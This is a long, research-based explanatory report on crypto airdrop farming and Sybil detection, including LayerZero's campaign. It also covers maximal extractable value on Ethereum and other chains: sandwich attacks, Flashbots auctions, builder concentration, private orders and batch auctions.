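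Messias and colleagues traced what recipients of nine airdrops did with their tokens. They treated a transfer to an exchange as a sale.

| Airdrop | Share of tokens sold in the recipient's first transfer | Share of recipients who sent tokens to an exchange | Median time before they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | 66% | 77% | 1 day |
| 1inch | 59% | 60% | 2 hours |
| Optimism | 48% | 61% | 7 hours |
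| ENS | 47% | 52% | 1 day |
| Uniswap | 44% | 54% | 3 hours |
| Tornado Cash | 34% | 54% | 3 days |
| Arbitrum | 29% | 40% | 5 days |
| Arkham | 20% | 16% | 15 minutes |
| dYdX | 14% | 22% | 1 hour |

Quick sales don't prove that the sellers were farmers, because an honest user may also prefer cash to a volatile token. Uniswap's recipients sold quickly even though few of them could have planned for the airdrop. Optimism had disqualified more than 17,000 suspicious wallets, according to The Defiant, and the remaining recipients still sold nearly half their tokens at the first opportunity. The highest figure, Lido's, comes from only 516 recipients.

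A better test is whether people keep using the service. The researchers examined this for Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain that offers cheaper transactions. After Arbitrum's airdrop in March 2023, the number of active addresses stayed about 50 percent above its earlier level, but transactions per address fell by more than a quarter. The value of users' deposits rose by more than half and stayed at that level.

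Optimism and ZKsync also gained many addresses in the same months without an airdrop. That makes Arbitrum's growth look less impressive, but the comparison is imperfect because some of ZKsync's new users were probably farming for its future airdrop.

Messias and colleagues suggest that projects offer discounts on future fees instead of tokens. A discount costs the project money only when people come back, and it is worth little to someone who doesn't intend to use the service. For that reason, it may also attract fewer newcomers than free tokens do.

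### What farming could earn

Hop asked its users to report farmers and disqualified those it confirmed, which produced a public list of 150 groups with 3,551 addresses. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used this list to estimate what the farmers would have made if nobody had caught them.

Each qualifying address was due about 330 tokens, worth $44 at launch. Hop doubled this for addresses that had moved at least $2,000, tripled it for those that had moved at least $3,000, and applied a further multiplier for early use. An address that had moved $2,000 and earned an early-use multiplier of 1.5 would have received tokens worth $131. Moving more than $3,000 earned no extra tokens, so a farmer did best to stop just above a threshold and open another address. Not all farmers did this; one address on the list had moved more than $85,000.

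After fees, 104 of the 150 groups (69.3 percent) would have made a profit, usually less than $10,000. In most groups, the average reward per address was under $200. The other 46 would have lost money even if they had escaped detection, because their fees exceeded their rewards.

These estimates leave out software and labor costs, which would reduce the profits. They also cover only farmers who were identified, and those who hid better may also have run their operations better.

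### LayerZero's offer to farmers

LayerZero had almost 6 million addresses to sort through when it took a snapshot of past activity on May 1, 2024. Two days later it made farmers an offer (Mitch, 2024, *Addressing Sybil Activity*). Farmers who identified their own addresses within 14 days would keep 15 percent of their tokens. LayerZero would then publish a list of the farmers it had found, who would get nothing. Finally, it would invite the public to report others and pay informers 10 percent of the tokens that each exposed farmer would have received.

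The announcement defined farming broadly and contained the line "If you think you are a sybil, you are most likely a sybil." The definition covered people who ran thousands of addresses, but also anyone who had sent a cent back and forth just to have used a particular blockchain.

Suppose a farmer's addresses are due 50,000 tokens. Confessing brings in 15 percent of them, or 7,500. Staying silent brings in an average of 20,000 if the chance of escape is 40 percent, and 5,000 if it is 10 percent. To confess, a farmer has to believe that the chance of escape is below 15 percent, meaning that LayerZero or an informer is more than 85 percent likely to find the addresses. Luo and colleagues derive the same rule for any share a project might offer. Confessing brings in more when the chance of escape is smaller than that share.

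The threat of informers made the offer more persuasive. If LayerZero's own analysis missed 40 percent of farmers and informers missed 35 percent of those, a farmer's chance of escape would be 14 percent, just low enough to make confessing worthwhile. A cautious farmer might confess even with a higher chance of escape, to be sure of getting something. A farmer with several separate groups of addresses could also confess to the most obvious group and keep quiet about the rest.

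By May 13, the owners of up to 100,000 addresses had confessed, according to ForkLog (2024). LayerZero and two analytics firms had meanwhile flagged more than 2 million addresses as suspicious. They then tightened their criteria to avoid accusing honest users, which cut the list to 803,093, as Adebajo reports in *LayerZero to Begin Reward Distribution for Sybil Bounty Hunters*. The published list included the addresses whose owners had confessed, which made up to about one in eight of the total. Nobody knows how many of the 1.2 million addresses that were dropped belonged to honest users and how many to farmers.

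### Informers and false accusations

The public hunt began on May 18. LayerZero required each report to name at least 20 addresses and to explain a method with a low risk of flagging real users by mistake. It would pay for only the first eligible report of an address, which gave informers a reason to report quickly.

LayerZero's public hunt for Sybil attackers received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours, according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024). Some users complained of knowingly false reports and tried to have the accusers' accounts removed from GitHub, the site that hosted the hunt. Some accusers opened new accounts and posted new lists. LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, paused the hunt for a day or two and proposed a deposit of about $60 per report.

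LayerZero had recreated the problem it was trying to solve, because filing a report was free and might earn a reward. People filed as many reports as they could, just as farmers had opened as many addresses as possible. Requiring a deposit, which LayerZero would keep if the report proved false, would discourage careless accusations, but it would also deter honest informers who didn't trust LayerZero to judge their reports fairly.

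### What the campaign achieved

In June, Pellegrino announced that 1.28 million addresses qualified. They could claim about 85 million tokens. In remarks reported by The Defiant, Pellegrino said that roughly 1 million addresses had been farming and that almost 10 million tokens would go to other users instead of farmers. Those tokens were worth nearly $40 million at the opening price of about $4.

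The campaign therefore withheld an average of only about 10 tokens per farming address, while each qualifying address was due about 66. ForkLog's *LayerZero Initiates ZRO Token Airdrop* reports that LayerZero cut rewards for costless transfers by 80 percent, so many farming addresses may have been due little or nothing anyway. Nobody knows how many of the 1.28 million qualifying addresses belonged to farmers, so the total withheld doesn't show how much farmers still took.

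LayerZero also required everyone to donate $0.10 per token to a fund for Ethereum's developers before claiming. Critics called this a tax. The donation was about 2.5 percent of the token's opening price for users and farmers alike, so it did nothing to tell them apart.

Daily LayerZero messages fell from 348,000 on the day before the snapshot to 31,000 on June 17, according to The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024). They recovered to about 300,000 later that week, but token claims opened on June 20, so the recovery may not mean that people were using the service again for reasons other than the giveaway.

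FXStreet (2024) reports that Zach Rynes of Chainlink, which offers a competing service, called the campaign "a bit hypocritical." Rynes argued that LayerZero had benefited from farmers' activity for years and could have excluded them by writing better eligibility rules. The 91 percent fall in messages suggests that much of the earlier activity was meant to earn tokens. Better rules would have helped, but LayerZero would still have needed a way to link each farmer's addresses.

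### How investigators link addresses

Bots tend to perform the same actions with similar amounts, so investigators look for addresses with matching histories. Liu and Zhu point out that a match isn't enough on its own, because honest users who follow the same online tutorial may have matching histories too.

Investigators therefore also trace where each address got its money. A new address needs funds to pay its first fees, and a farmer has to send them from somewhere. Some farmers fund every address from a central one, so a diagram of the transfers looks like a star. Others pass the same money from each address to the next, which forms a chain. In 83 of the 150 Hop groups, a single address had funded more than 80 percent of the others.

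Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, trained software to recognize such patterns. It uses the times when an address first received money for fees, first made a transaction and first took part in an airdrop activity, along with transfers up to two steps away. The data came from an airdrop by the exchange Binance and covered 193,701 addresses, of which 23,240 were labeled as farmers.

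The software found 92 percent of the labeled farmers, and 94 percent of the addresses it flagged were labeled farmers. At those rates, it would catch about 21,300 farming addresses in a dataset of this size, miss 1,900 and wrongly flag 1,300.

However, the labels came from earlier detection work. Investigators picked out suspicious addresses by hand and with clustering software, then removed those whose owners appealed successfully. Any farmer they missed is labelled an honest user. If there were really 40,000 farming addresses, the software tested against these labels would have found little more than half of them, even if all 1,300 addresses it seemed to flag wrongly belonged to farmers.

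Farmers can also change their behavior once they know what investigators look for. For example, they could fund each address with a separate withdrawal from a large exchange and spread the activity over random dates. The researchers had removed exchanges' wallets from their data, so separate withdrawals would hide the common source of the money. They had also left out addresses active for more than a year, which excludes the most patient farmers. A more convincing test would train the software on one airdrop and try it on a later one, after farmers had time to adapt. Detection can still be useful even if farmers evade it, because separate withdrawals and long delays make each address more expensive.

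Some mistakes are inevitable, so a project might reduce the rewards of suspicious addresses instead of canceling them. *ZAPs* (Akshay, Gurukiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lowers the reward in stages as the evidence of farming gets stronger, so an honest user who is wrongly suspected loses only part of it. Zeru Finance, the company behind the system, reports that the system cut the share of rewards going to farmers by 56 percent in live campaigns, but the company can count only the farmers it recognizes.

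### Delayed payment and random checks

A project can also delay payment, which is called vesting, and check claims at random in the meantime. Javarone, Leonardos and Ventre (2026), in *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms*, work out how the two combine. They assume that the project can link all of a farmer's addresses, so that exposing one costs the farmer every reward as well as a penalty. Farming doesn't pay at any scale if

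qᵀR ≤ k + T × L × F

Here R is the reward per address, T is the number of periods before payment, q is the chance that a farmed address stays eligible from one period to the next, k is the cost of each address and its claim, and F is the penalty. L measures the risk of exposure in each period and equals −ln(1 − as), where a is the share of claims the project checks and s is the chance that a check exposes a false one.

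The left side is what an address can expect to earn if nobody catches the farmer. The right side is what the address costs, plus the added risk of paying the penalty.

With a reward of 100, a wait of four periods, an 85 percent chance of remaining eligible each period, a cost of 10 and a penalty of 50, the left side is 52.2. If a check exposes a false claim 60 percent of the time, the project has to check about 32 percent of claims each period to make the right side equal. At that rate, a single farmed address has a 57 percent chance of exposure before payment is due, and a group of five has a 99 percent chance. Without any checks, the farmer would gain 42 on every address and open as many as possible.

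Waiting alone would also deter this farmer, but the wait would have to last more than 14 periods. Honest users drop out too, at 5 percent per period in the example, so they would lose about half their expected reward over 14 periods, compared with 19 percent over four.

The penalty is difficult to collect because an anonymous farmer can abandon an address. The project would need to hold a deposit, which honest users would also have to put up. Without a penalty, a farmer with one address still makes an average profit of 12 under the same checks. Adding a second linked address turns that into a small loss, because the farmer forfeits both rewards if either address is caught. But if the project can't link the addresses, the farmer makes an average of 12 on each and again has no reason to stop.

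The model also assumes that farmers are more likely than honest users to drop out while they wait. That may be wrong for automated farming, since software can keep an account active for months more reliably than a busy person. A long wait might then remove more honest users than farmers.

### Could a project benefit from farmers?

Aviv Yaish and Benjamin Livshits, two of the researchers who studied the nine airdrops, argue in *TierDrop* that farmers can help a project grow. An exchange with more money on deposit can handle larger trades without moving the price, so farmers' deposits may attract honest users who would otherwise choose a rival.

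Messias and colleagues summarize a model in which farmers can qualify more cheaply than honest users but get less out of the service itself. If the project spends a fixed amount on every address, farmers can keep opening new ones and the project's cost has no limit. The project can limit its losses by deciding in advance how many tokens to give away and dividing them equally.

This protects the project's budget but not its users' share. Suppose the project divides 1 million tokens among 10,000 honest users, who get 100 each. If farmers add 90,000 addresses, each address gets 10. The honest users are better off only if the farmers' activity makes the service worth more than 90 extra tokens to each of them.

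That is most plausible when a project rewards deposits and the money stays, as it did on Arbitrum. It is much less plausible for a service like LayerZero, where one person's pointless messages do little to improve the service for anyone else.

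## How does MEV arise, and who keeps the money?

An MEV trader profits by seeing other people's trades before they take effect and placing a transaction in the right position among them. The trader can do this from one address, while an airdrop farmer needs hundreds.

Most research on MEV concerns Ethereum, which now adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. A transaction normally waits in the public mempool before it enters a block. Each sender offers a fee, and whoever assembles the block has usually put the transactions with the highest fees first. A trader can therefore place a transaction just ahead of someone else's by offering a slightly higher fee, or just behind it by offering a slightly lower one.

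*SoK*, the 2026 survey, traces this problem to a Reddit post from August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched. In it, a trader using the name pmcgoohan warned that miners, who then assembled the blocks, could put their own trades on either side of a customer's.

### How an automated exchange sets prices

Many trades on Ethereum go through automated exchanges such as Uniswap. Customers trade with a pool, a program that holds reserves of two tokens. If the pool holds x of one token and y of the other, a common rule is that every trade must leave x × y unchanged. Buying a token makes it scarcer in the pool, which raises its price.

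Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, and 2,000,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. Then k is 2 billion and the price starts at 2,000 USDC per ETH. A customer who spends 100,000 USDC raises the pool's USDC to 2,100,000. Its ETH must fall to 2 billion ÷ 2,100,000, or 952.38, so the customer gets 47.62 ETH at an average price of 2,100 USDC. The next buyer will face a price of about 2,205 USDC. The price has risen without any cheating, because the trade was large relative to the pool.

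### Which kinds of MEV are useful?

If other exchanges are still selling ETH at 2,000 USDC, a trader can buy 47.62 ETH there for about 95,240 USDC and sell it to the pool for 100,000. This trade, called arbitrage, earns the trader about 4,760 USDC and returns the pool's price to 2,000, so the next customer doesn't pay an outdated price. Automated exchanges depend on such trades to keep their prices in line with the market.

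Blockchain lending services require borrowers to put up tokens worth more than the loan. If those tokens lose too much value, anyone may repay the debt and take them at a discount. This is called liquidation, and it is useful to lenders because they get their money back, though the borrower loses the amount of the discount.

In both cases the useful work needs doing only once. A bot that copies somebody else's pending arbitrage and pays a higher fee to go first adds nothing, because the original trade would have corrected the price anyway.

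In a sandwich attack, the trader does no useful work at all. Suppose an attacker sees the customer's 100,000 USDC purchase in the mempool and places one trade before it and one after:

| Trade | What the trader gets | ETH left in pool | USDC left in pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker spends 50,000 USDC | 24.39 ETH | 975.61 | 2,050,000 |
| Victim spends 100,000 USDC | 45.38 ETH | 930.23 | 2,150,000 |
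| Attacker sells 24.39 ETH | About 54,930 USDC | 954.62 | About 2,095,070 |

The attacker gains about 4,930 USDC, and the victim gets 2.24 ETH less than they would have without the attack. The arbitrageur made almost as much but took nothing from the customer, whose trade had already gone through.

*A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Torres and colleagues, 2022) counted about 3.5 million arbitrages, 1 million sandwiches and 33,000 liquidations on Ethereum between May 2020 and March 2022. Most of these MEV trades were arbitrages, which are potentially useful, but the count includes copied arbitrages and doesn't show how much money each kind of trade made.

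### How a price tolerance limits the loss

Customers can limit the damage by setting the worst price they will accept. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the customer in the example would require at least 47.14 ETH, and the exchange would cancel the trade if it couldn't deliver that. The attack in the table would fail because it leaves the customer with 4.7 percent less than the original quote.

The attacker could still profit from a smaller attack. Spending about 10,320 USDC first would push the customer's trade exactly to the 1 percent limit and gain the attacker about 1,050 USDC. The customer would lose 0.48 ETH, the most this tolerance allows. Real attackers also pay trading fees and bid for their position in the block, so a tight tolerance can make a modest trade unprofitable to attack.

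Setting the tolerance to zero would stop sandwiches, but any ordinary purchase that went first would also cancel the trade. The customer would have to try again and would usually still owe a fee for the failed attempt.

### Bidding wars in the open

At first, bots competed for MEV by raising their fees in the public mempool. In the 2018 fight over the mispriced Free Coin order, Daian and colleagues recorded one bot sending 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and another sending 43 in 12.1 seconds. The bids started at about 25 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of computation. The winning bid, 134 gwei, came within five seconds. It cost the winner about $5 and brought in about $267.

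The bots hadn't detected that the race was over, so they kept bidding until one offered 8,856 gwei. Winning at that price would have cost about 1 ETH for a trade worth only 0.79 ETH. The bid could still make sense because miners also charged the loser for a failed attempt. Based on the computation both transactions actually used, the bot would have lost 0.26 ETH if its previous bid had failed, but only 0.21 ETH if its new bid had won.

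These wars also affected ordinary users. Failed attempts took up space in blocks, and users in a hurry had to outbid the bots. Flashbots, a research organization formed to deal with MEV, estimated that Ethereum could handle at least 2.4 percent more activity without inefficient extraction. That is a small share, but when blocks are full, a little extra demand can raise the fee for everyone.

Daian and colleagues also warned that MEV could threaten the blockchain itself. If a past block contained enough MEV, a miner might profit by rewriting it to take the money, which would make completed payments less certain.

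Across 138,948 risk-free trades, the winning bot kept a median of 65 percent of the revenue. Many bots faced no rival, and those that did learned to raise their bids by little more than 12.5 percent, the minimum that common Ethereum software allowed. In the paper's model, this is a kind of unspoken cooperation, in which each bot raises slowly because a rival would answer any large jump by bidding until no profit was left. The model predicted that in a secret auction, where bots couldn't respond to each other, they would have to offer nearly everything they expected to make.

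### Flashbots makes the bids secret

Flashbots introduced such an auction in early 2021. In Flashbots' *Frontrunning the MEV Crisis*, the organization argued that somebody would extract MEV in any case, and that without an open system it would become "an insiders' game" between large miners and traders. The auction worked as follows:

1. A searcher finds an opportunity and puts the necessary transactions into a bundle, which must run in a fixed order or not at all. For a sandwich, the bundle includes the victim's transaction.
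2. The searcher sends the bundle privately to a relay, along with an offer to the miner.
3. The relay passes it to participating miners, who choose the most profitable bundles. Flashbots bans any miner who alters one.
4. The searcher pays only if the bundle gets into a block.

In March 2021, searchers submitted more than 4 million bundles, but only 5,423 got into blocks, according to Flashbots (2021). The losing bids no longer took up space on the blockchain. Miners earned an extra 0.2 ETH on average for each block that contained a bundle, so they had good reason to join. By May, miners with 97.6 percent of Ethereum's computing power were taking part.

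There is better evidence that the auction removed many failed bids than that it lowered ordinary users' fees for long. Flashbots saw fewer extremely high bids in the mempool, and Weintraub and colleagues found that fees fell steeply in early April 2021, before either of the two nearest upgrades to Ethereum. They suggest that fees fell because ordinary users no longer had to compete with the bots. But fees rose again later that year, and they also depend on how many people want to trade. According to Weintraub and colleagues, a theoretical analysis in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (2021) concluded that Flashbots doesn't reduce congestion.

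The auction shifted profit from searchers to miners. Searchers averaged 0.02 ETH per sandwich through Flashbots and 0.13 ETH outside it. Miners averaged 0.125 ETH through Flashbots and 0.048 ETH outside it. A 2022 survey of MEV countermeasures, also titled *SoK*, cites a study in which miners made 65.9 percent of all MEV profits. The winning bots had kept about that share a few years earlier, although the two studies measured different sets of trades.

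Searchers could avoid the auction, but bidding publicly again would show every rival what to copy, so some moved to other private channels instead. Between November 2021 and March 2022, 81 percent of sandwiches went through Flashbots, 13 percent went through other private channels and fewer than 6 percent used the public mempool.

### Separating the builder from the validator

In September 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who each deposit at least 32 ETH and are chosen at random to add blocks. Arranging a block for maximum profit takes fast computers and trading expertise. If validators had to do this alone, large companies would earn more per block than hobbyists and could use the extra income to gain a larger share of validation.

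MEV-Boost, software developed by Flashbots, lets validators sell the job of building blocks. Searchers send bundles to builders, who combine them with other transactions into complete blocks. Each builder sends its block to a relay, along with an offer of payment to the validator. The relay shows the validator the highest offer but not the block's contents, so the validator can't steal the trades inside. After the validator commits to that block, the relay publishes it. Builders constantly revise their offers, and in late 2024 they submitted nearly 2,000 versions in a typical 12-second auction.

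By early November 2022, validators were buying more than 85 percent of blocks this way. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that even a validator at the 25th percentile of those who bought blocks generally earned more than one at the 75th percentile of those who built their own. Since Ethereum picks validators at random, luck is unlikely to explain the gap. A hobbyist could now earn about as much from a block as a large company could, which was the purpose of the separation.

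Validators also got most of the money, making on average more than ten times as much per block as builders. By the study's count, only 14.4 percent of the value of these blocks came from MEV. The true share was higher, because the study counted only sandwiches, liquidations and arbitrage within the blockchain and left out trades against conventional exchanges.

The system requires validators to trust the relays. In October 2022 a builder noticed that a relay called Manifold wasn't checking whether blocks contained the promised payment. The builder submitted blocks with false promises, and 184 of those blocks got onto the blockchain, leaving their validators with nothing.

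A proposed change would write the auction into Ethereum's rules and remove the need for relays. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated this change in *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* and found that validators would receive 95.4 percent of each block's value. Profits would still be far more unequal than if validators built their own blocks, because a few efficient builders would win most of the auctions. The simulation doesn't compare the proposal with the present auction, which already has much the same problem.

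### Why so few builders win

The builder market was fairly open at first. *Time to Bribe* (2023) found that no builder had more than 20 percent of it. In the six months to March 2024, *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024) counted 39 builders that won at least one auction, but three of them produced about 80 percent of the blocks. By late 2025 one builder, Titan, was producing about half of all blocks, and the top three more than 90 percent.

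*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all market shares. The index for builders was 2.5 times what it had been for miners before the 2022 change. The right to add blocks was still widely spread, but fewer companies than before decided what went into them.

The usual explanation is that builders have exclusive access to valuable transactions. Suppose two builders can both include transactions worth 1 ETH in fees, and the first also has exclusive transactions worth 0.3 ETH, while the second has 0.1 ETH worth. The second builder can't offer the validator more than 1.1 ETH without losing money, so the first wins by offering slightly more and keeps almost 0.2 ETH. The shared transactions don't affect who wins, because both builders offer the validator their full value. Searchers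 then prefer the builder that wins most often, since their trades are more likely to get into a block, so that builder gets even more exclusive transactions.

*How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025) tested this with a rare dataset that included losing blocks. Transactions that appeared in only one builder's blocks accounted for 77 to 84 percent of fees. But senders who always used the same builder accounted for only 7 to 8.4 percent of the value of those transactions. Most of the value therefore came from senders who switched between builders, which suggests that permanent deals matter less than the term "exclusive" implies.

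The data covered only eight minutes and came from a single relay. Beaverbuild, then one of the biggest builders, sent few of its blocks to that relay, so some transactions that seemed exclusive to a rival may also have been in Beaverbuild blocks that the data missed.

*Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of transactions instead. It found 75 trading programs whose payments went to particular builders much more than those builders' market shares would predict. These programs supplied 70.5 percent of builders' trading revenue. A program could count as exclusive even if it sometimes used other builders or changed which builder it mainly paid, so this finding is compatible with the low share of permanent relationships in the eight-minute sample.

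Exclusive access seems to have mattered most while the leaders were establishing themselves. Titan's and Beaverbuild's market shares rose and fell with their exclusive revenue from late 2023 to late 2024, but the connection then weakened. Small builders with lucrative exclusive deals didn't grow much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the separation of roles itself leads to concentration, partly because an offer that is 0.001 ETH too low earns nothing. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't rule out other causes, such as better software.

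Flashbots, Beaverbuild and Nethermind launched BuilderNet to share transactions among builders and reduce concentration. It produced 25.5 percent of blocks by January 2026. But its transactions came from almost the same sources as Beaverbuild's, so it seems to have mainly replaced Beaverbuild, an existing leader.

Validators still get most of the money in this market, but builders decide which transactions to include and can delay the rest. In their eight minutes of data, Pahari and Canidio found 12 apparently ordinary trades that went to a single builder first and reached the public mempool later. A sandwich attack then hit one of them.

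### Why estimates of the total differ

The 2026 survey collects estimates that range from a few million dollars to several hundred million:

| Estimate | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| At least $6 million | Risk-free trades within a single transaction | Up to early 2019 |
| $18.4 million | Profits from front-running attacks | July 2015 to November 2020 |
| About $675 million | Arbitrage and sandwiches | Before September 2022 |
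| $233.8 million | Trades by 19 searchers between blockchain and conventional exchanges | August 2023 to March 2025 |
| $8.65 million | Arbitrage between different blockchains | September 2023 to August 2024 |

These figures can't be added up to get a total, because there are gaps between them and only some subtract costs. The arbitrage between blockchains involved $869 million of trading, which brought in $10.05 million of revenue and $8.65 million of profit, and a headline could truthfully use any of the three.

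Some researchers estimate how much money traders could have taken, which is always at least as much as they did take. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* found that attackers took 62 ETH, or 63 percent of what was available, from one set of sandwich opportunities.

The results also depend on how thoroughly researchers search. Weintraub and colleagues' software missed any sandwich whose two halves were in different blocks. Trades against conventional exchanges are even harder to find, because only one half appears on the blockchain, where it looks like an ordinary purchase. An earlier study identified 13 programs that made such trades, or similar ones between blockchains. Zhang and colleagues found 322, and the newly identified ones accounted for about 40 percent of what the group paid to builders. Most published totals are therefore probably too low, though software can also mistake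 ordinary trades for MEV.

### Did the auctions tame MEV or entrench it?

*Flash Boys 2.0* has authors on both sides of this dispute. Philip Daian, its first author, helped run Flashbots. Ari Juels, a co-author, later joined in calling services of this kind "theft." The computer scientist Edward Felten called them "a poorly designed tax on users."

Flashbots' defenders can point to two real improvements: bots no longer fill blocks with failed bids, and validators don't need any trading skill to earn a share of MEV. The danger Flashbots described in 2020 was also real, since traders were already offering large miners private deals.

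Critics reply that Flashbots made extraction easier and more respectable. Weintraub and colleagues conclude that it increased the number of MEV transactions. This is hard to prove, because trading on automated exchanges was also growing quickly and would have created more opportunities anyway. The critics have better evidence that MEV became a permanent part of how Ethereum works. Validators got more than 92 percent of blocks through MEV-Boost in late 2025, so a reform that left more money with traders would reduce validators' income, much as a limit on ticket resale would reduce Ticketmaster's.

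The auctions are easier to defend for arbitrage than for sandwich attacks. Arbitrage does the necessary job of correcting the exchanges' prices, and it is better for the profit to go to thousands of validators than for bots to waste it on a race. Sandwich attacks serve no useful purpose, and the auctions give validators, who could otherwise be neutral, a share of what the attackers take.

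## Have hidden orders, batch trading or fees reduced MEV?

In March 2025 a trader tried to exchange 220,000 USDC for USDT, another token worth about a dollar, and received only about 5,000 USDT. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses this trade to introduce sandwich attacks. Attackers usually find victims in the public mempool. Users can avoid the mempool by sending their orders privately, but somebody still has to receive each order and put it in a block.

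### Who can see a hidden order?

On Ethereum, a private order goes straight to builders or to a service that forwards it to them. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) reports that half of all transactions took one of these routes by February 2025. Mancino and Rezzoli found 2,932 sandwich attacks on private orders in November and December 2024. The attacks cost victims about $409,000, and a single bot carried out about 65 percent of them.

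In the same two months, bots made 117,581 attacks on public orders. By the study's counts, sandwich attacks hit roughly one in 30 public trades and one in 2,800 private trades. Professional traders, who are harder to sandwich, often send their orders privately, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap is so wide that privacy itself probably helped a great deal.

Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, consider 2,932 too high, partly because gaps in the mempool records made some public orders look private. Their own study covers six blockchains over the three years to June 2026 and counts only bots that attack persistently:

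| Blockchain | How it protects orders | Sandwiches | Attackers' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Sends them only to the next few block producers | 28.0 million | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Shows them publicly but processes them by arrival time | 38,567 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | Lets users send them privately | 30,607 | $254,566 |
| Base | Sends them to a single operator | 1,889 | $2,416 |
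| Arbitrum | Sends them to a single operator | 0 | $0 |
| Monad | Sends them only to the next few block producers | 0 | $0 |

Monad only launched in November 2025, so its clean record means less than Arbitrum's.

On Ethereum, many private orders pass through an order-flow auction, which shows pending trades to searchers. Searchers bid to do arbitrage immediately after a trade, and the customer gets part of the proceeds. The auction rejects bids that would sandwich the customer, but a searcher who has seen the order can attack by another route. About two-thirds of the victims of successful attacks had appeared in at least one such auction.

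One auction, MEVBlocker, mixes real orders with decoys, while another, MEV-Share, reveals only some details of each order. A searcher who watches both can identify the real orders by matching transaction codes. A third, Blink, shows approved searchers everything and relies on them not to misuse it. The researchers couldn't prove where the attacker got any particular order, but all seven Ethereum bots seem to belong to one operator.

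Even with a leak, this operator couldn't place its trades right next to the victim's. A median of 58 other transactions came between its first trade and the victim's, and 131 between the victim's trade and its second. Any of those transactions could ruin the attack if it used the same pool.

### Why rollups saw so few sandwiches

Base and Arbitrum are rollups, networks that process transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum. On each, a single operator, the sequencer, receives the transactions and decides their order. Users have to trust the sequencer, but outsiders normally can't see pending transactions or buy a guaranteed position just before or after one.

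Gogol and colleagues looked for sandwich attacks on five rollups from January to September 2025. A simple search for trades in the right sequence flagged about 54,500 cases, but more than 95 percent failed basic economic checks. For example, an attacker should trade more when the victim does, but in most flagged cases the supposed attacker didn't. On every rollup, the median flagged case lost money.

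The researchers estimate that an attacker's trades would land in the right positions only 5 to 20 percent of the time. Suppose a correctly placed attack earns $4 before fees and each attempt costs $0.50 in fees. With a 10 percent chance of success, the attacker earns an average of $0.40 per attempt before fees and loses $0.10 after them.

The 1,889 sandwiches that Heimbach and colleagues found on Base hardly contradict this. They came in three short bursts, two of them outside the months that Gogol and colleagues studied. In the third, in early 2025, a bot spread each attack over neighboring blocks, while Gogol and colleagues searched only within single blocks. The bot's main victims were three wallets that made similar trades about every two minutes, so it could guess the next order without seeing it. It made 239 attacks and earned $206 before fees.

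Solana's users had to trust many more parties. Until March 2024, a service run by the company Jito showed searchers some pending orders. After Jito closed it, several organizations withdrew support from validators they suspected of helping attackers. Validators whose blocks contained unusually many attacks had accounted for 50 percent of all attacks, and their share fell to 2 percent.

The attacks continued, at about 46,000 a day after the first removals and 20,000 a day after the last. Most now spanned several blocks, and the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps. One app, Axiom, had marked 98.5 percent of its users' attacked orders with an instruction against front-running. The instruction applies only to bundles sent through Jito, and most of the attacks seem to have used another route. The study doesn't establish whether the apps leaked orders or just attracted trades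 that were easier to attack.

An encrypted mempool would reduce the need for trust. The user encrypts the order, and a group of key holders decrypts it only after the network has fixed the order's position. Builders can't read it in time to exploit it. But a wallet or app could still leak the order before encryption, and regular trades would remain easy to guess.

### Trading in batches

Tron tries to stop attackers by processing orders as they arrive, which it says blocks about 98 percent of front-running. Yet the bots that Heimbach and colleagues found there succeeded in 74 to 96 percent of their attacks, probably by seeing an order on one computer and getting their own to the block producer first.

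*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why stock exchanges have a similar problem. The paper studies two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other around New York. When one price moved, the other briefly lagged, and the fastest trader profited from the difference. Between 2005 and 2011, competition cut the median duration of these opportunities from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

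One proposal is to collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and trade them all at one price. A trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than everyone else then benefits only if news arrives just before the deadline, which happens about one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, rivals' orders enter the same batch and compete on price. If someone is still offering a share at $10.00 after news has made it worth $10.10, several buyers will bid the price up toward $10.10. Under continuous trading, the fastest buyer would get it for $10.00.

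Ethereum already groups transactions into blocks, but it runs them one after another at different prices, and sandwich attackers exploit those differences. A batch auction must also use a common price for the trades in a batch.

CoW Swap applies this idea to tokens. Customers sign orders stating the worst price they will accept, and firms called solvers compete to fill each batch on the best terms. Everyone trading the same pair of tokens in a batch gets the same price. Solvers can match customers with each other and send only the remainder to an exchange such as Uniswap.

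Suppose one customer wants to buy 47.62 ETH and another wants to sell 40. Matching their orders leaves only 7.62 ETH to buy from a pool. If the pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, that purchase would average about 2,015 USDC per ETH, instead of 2,100 for the full 47.62. An attacker also has a much smaller trade to exploit.

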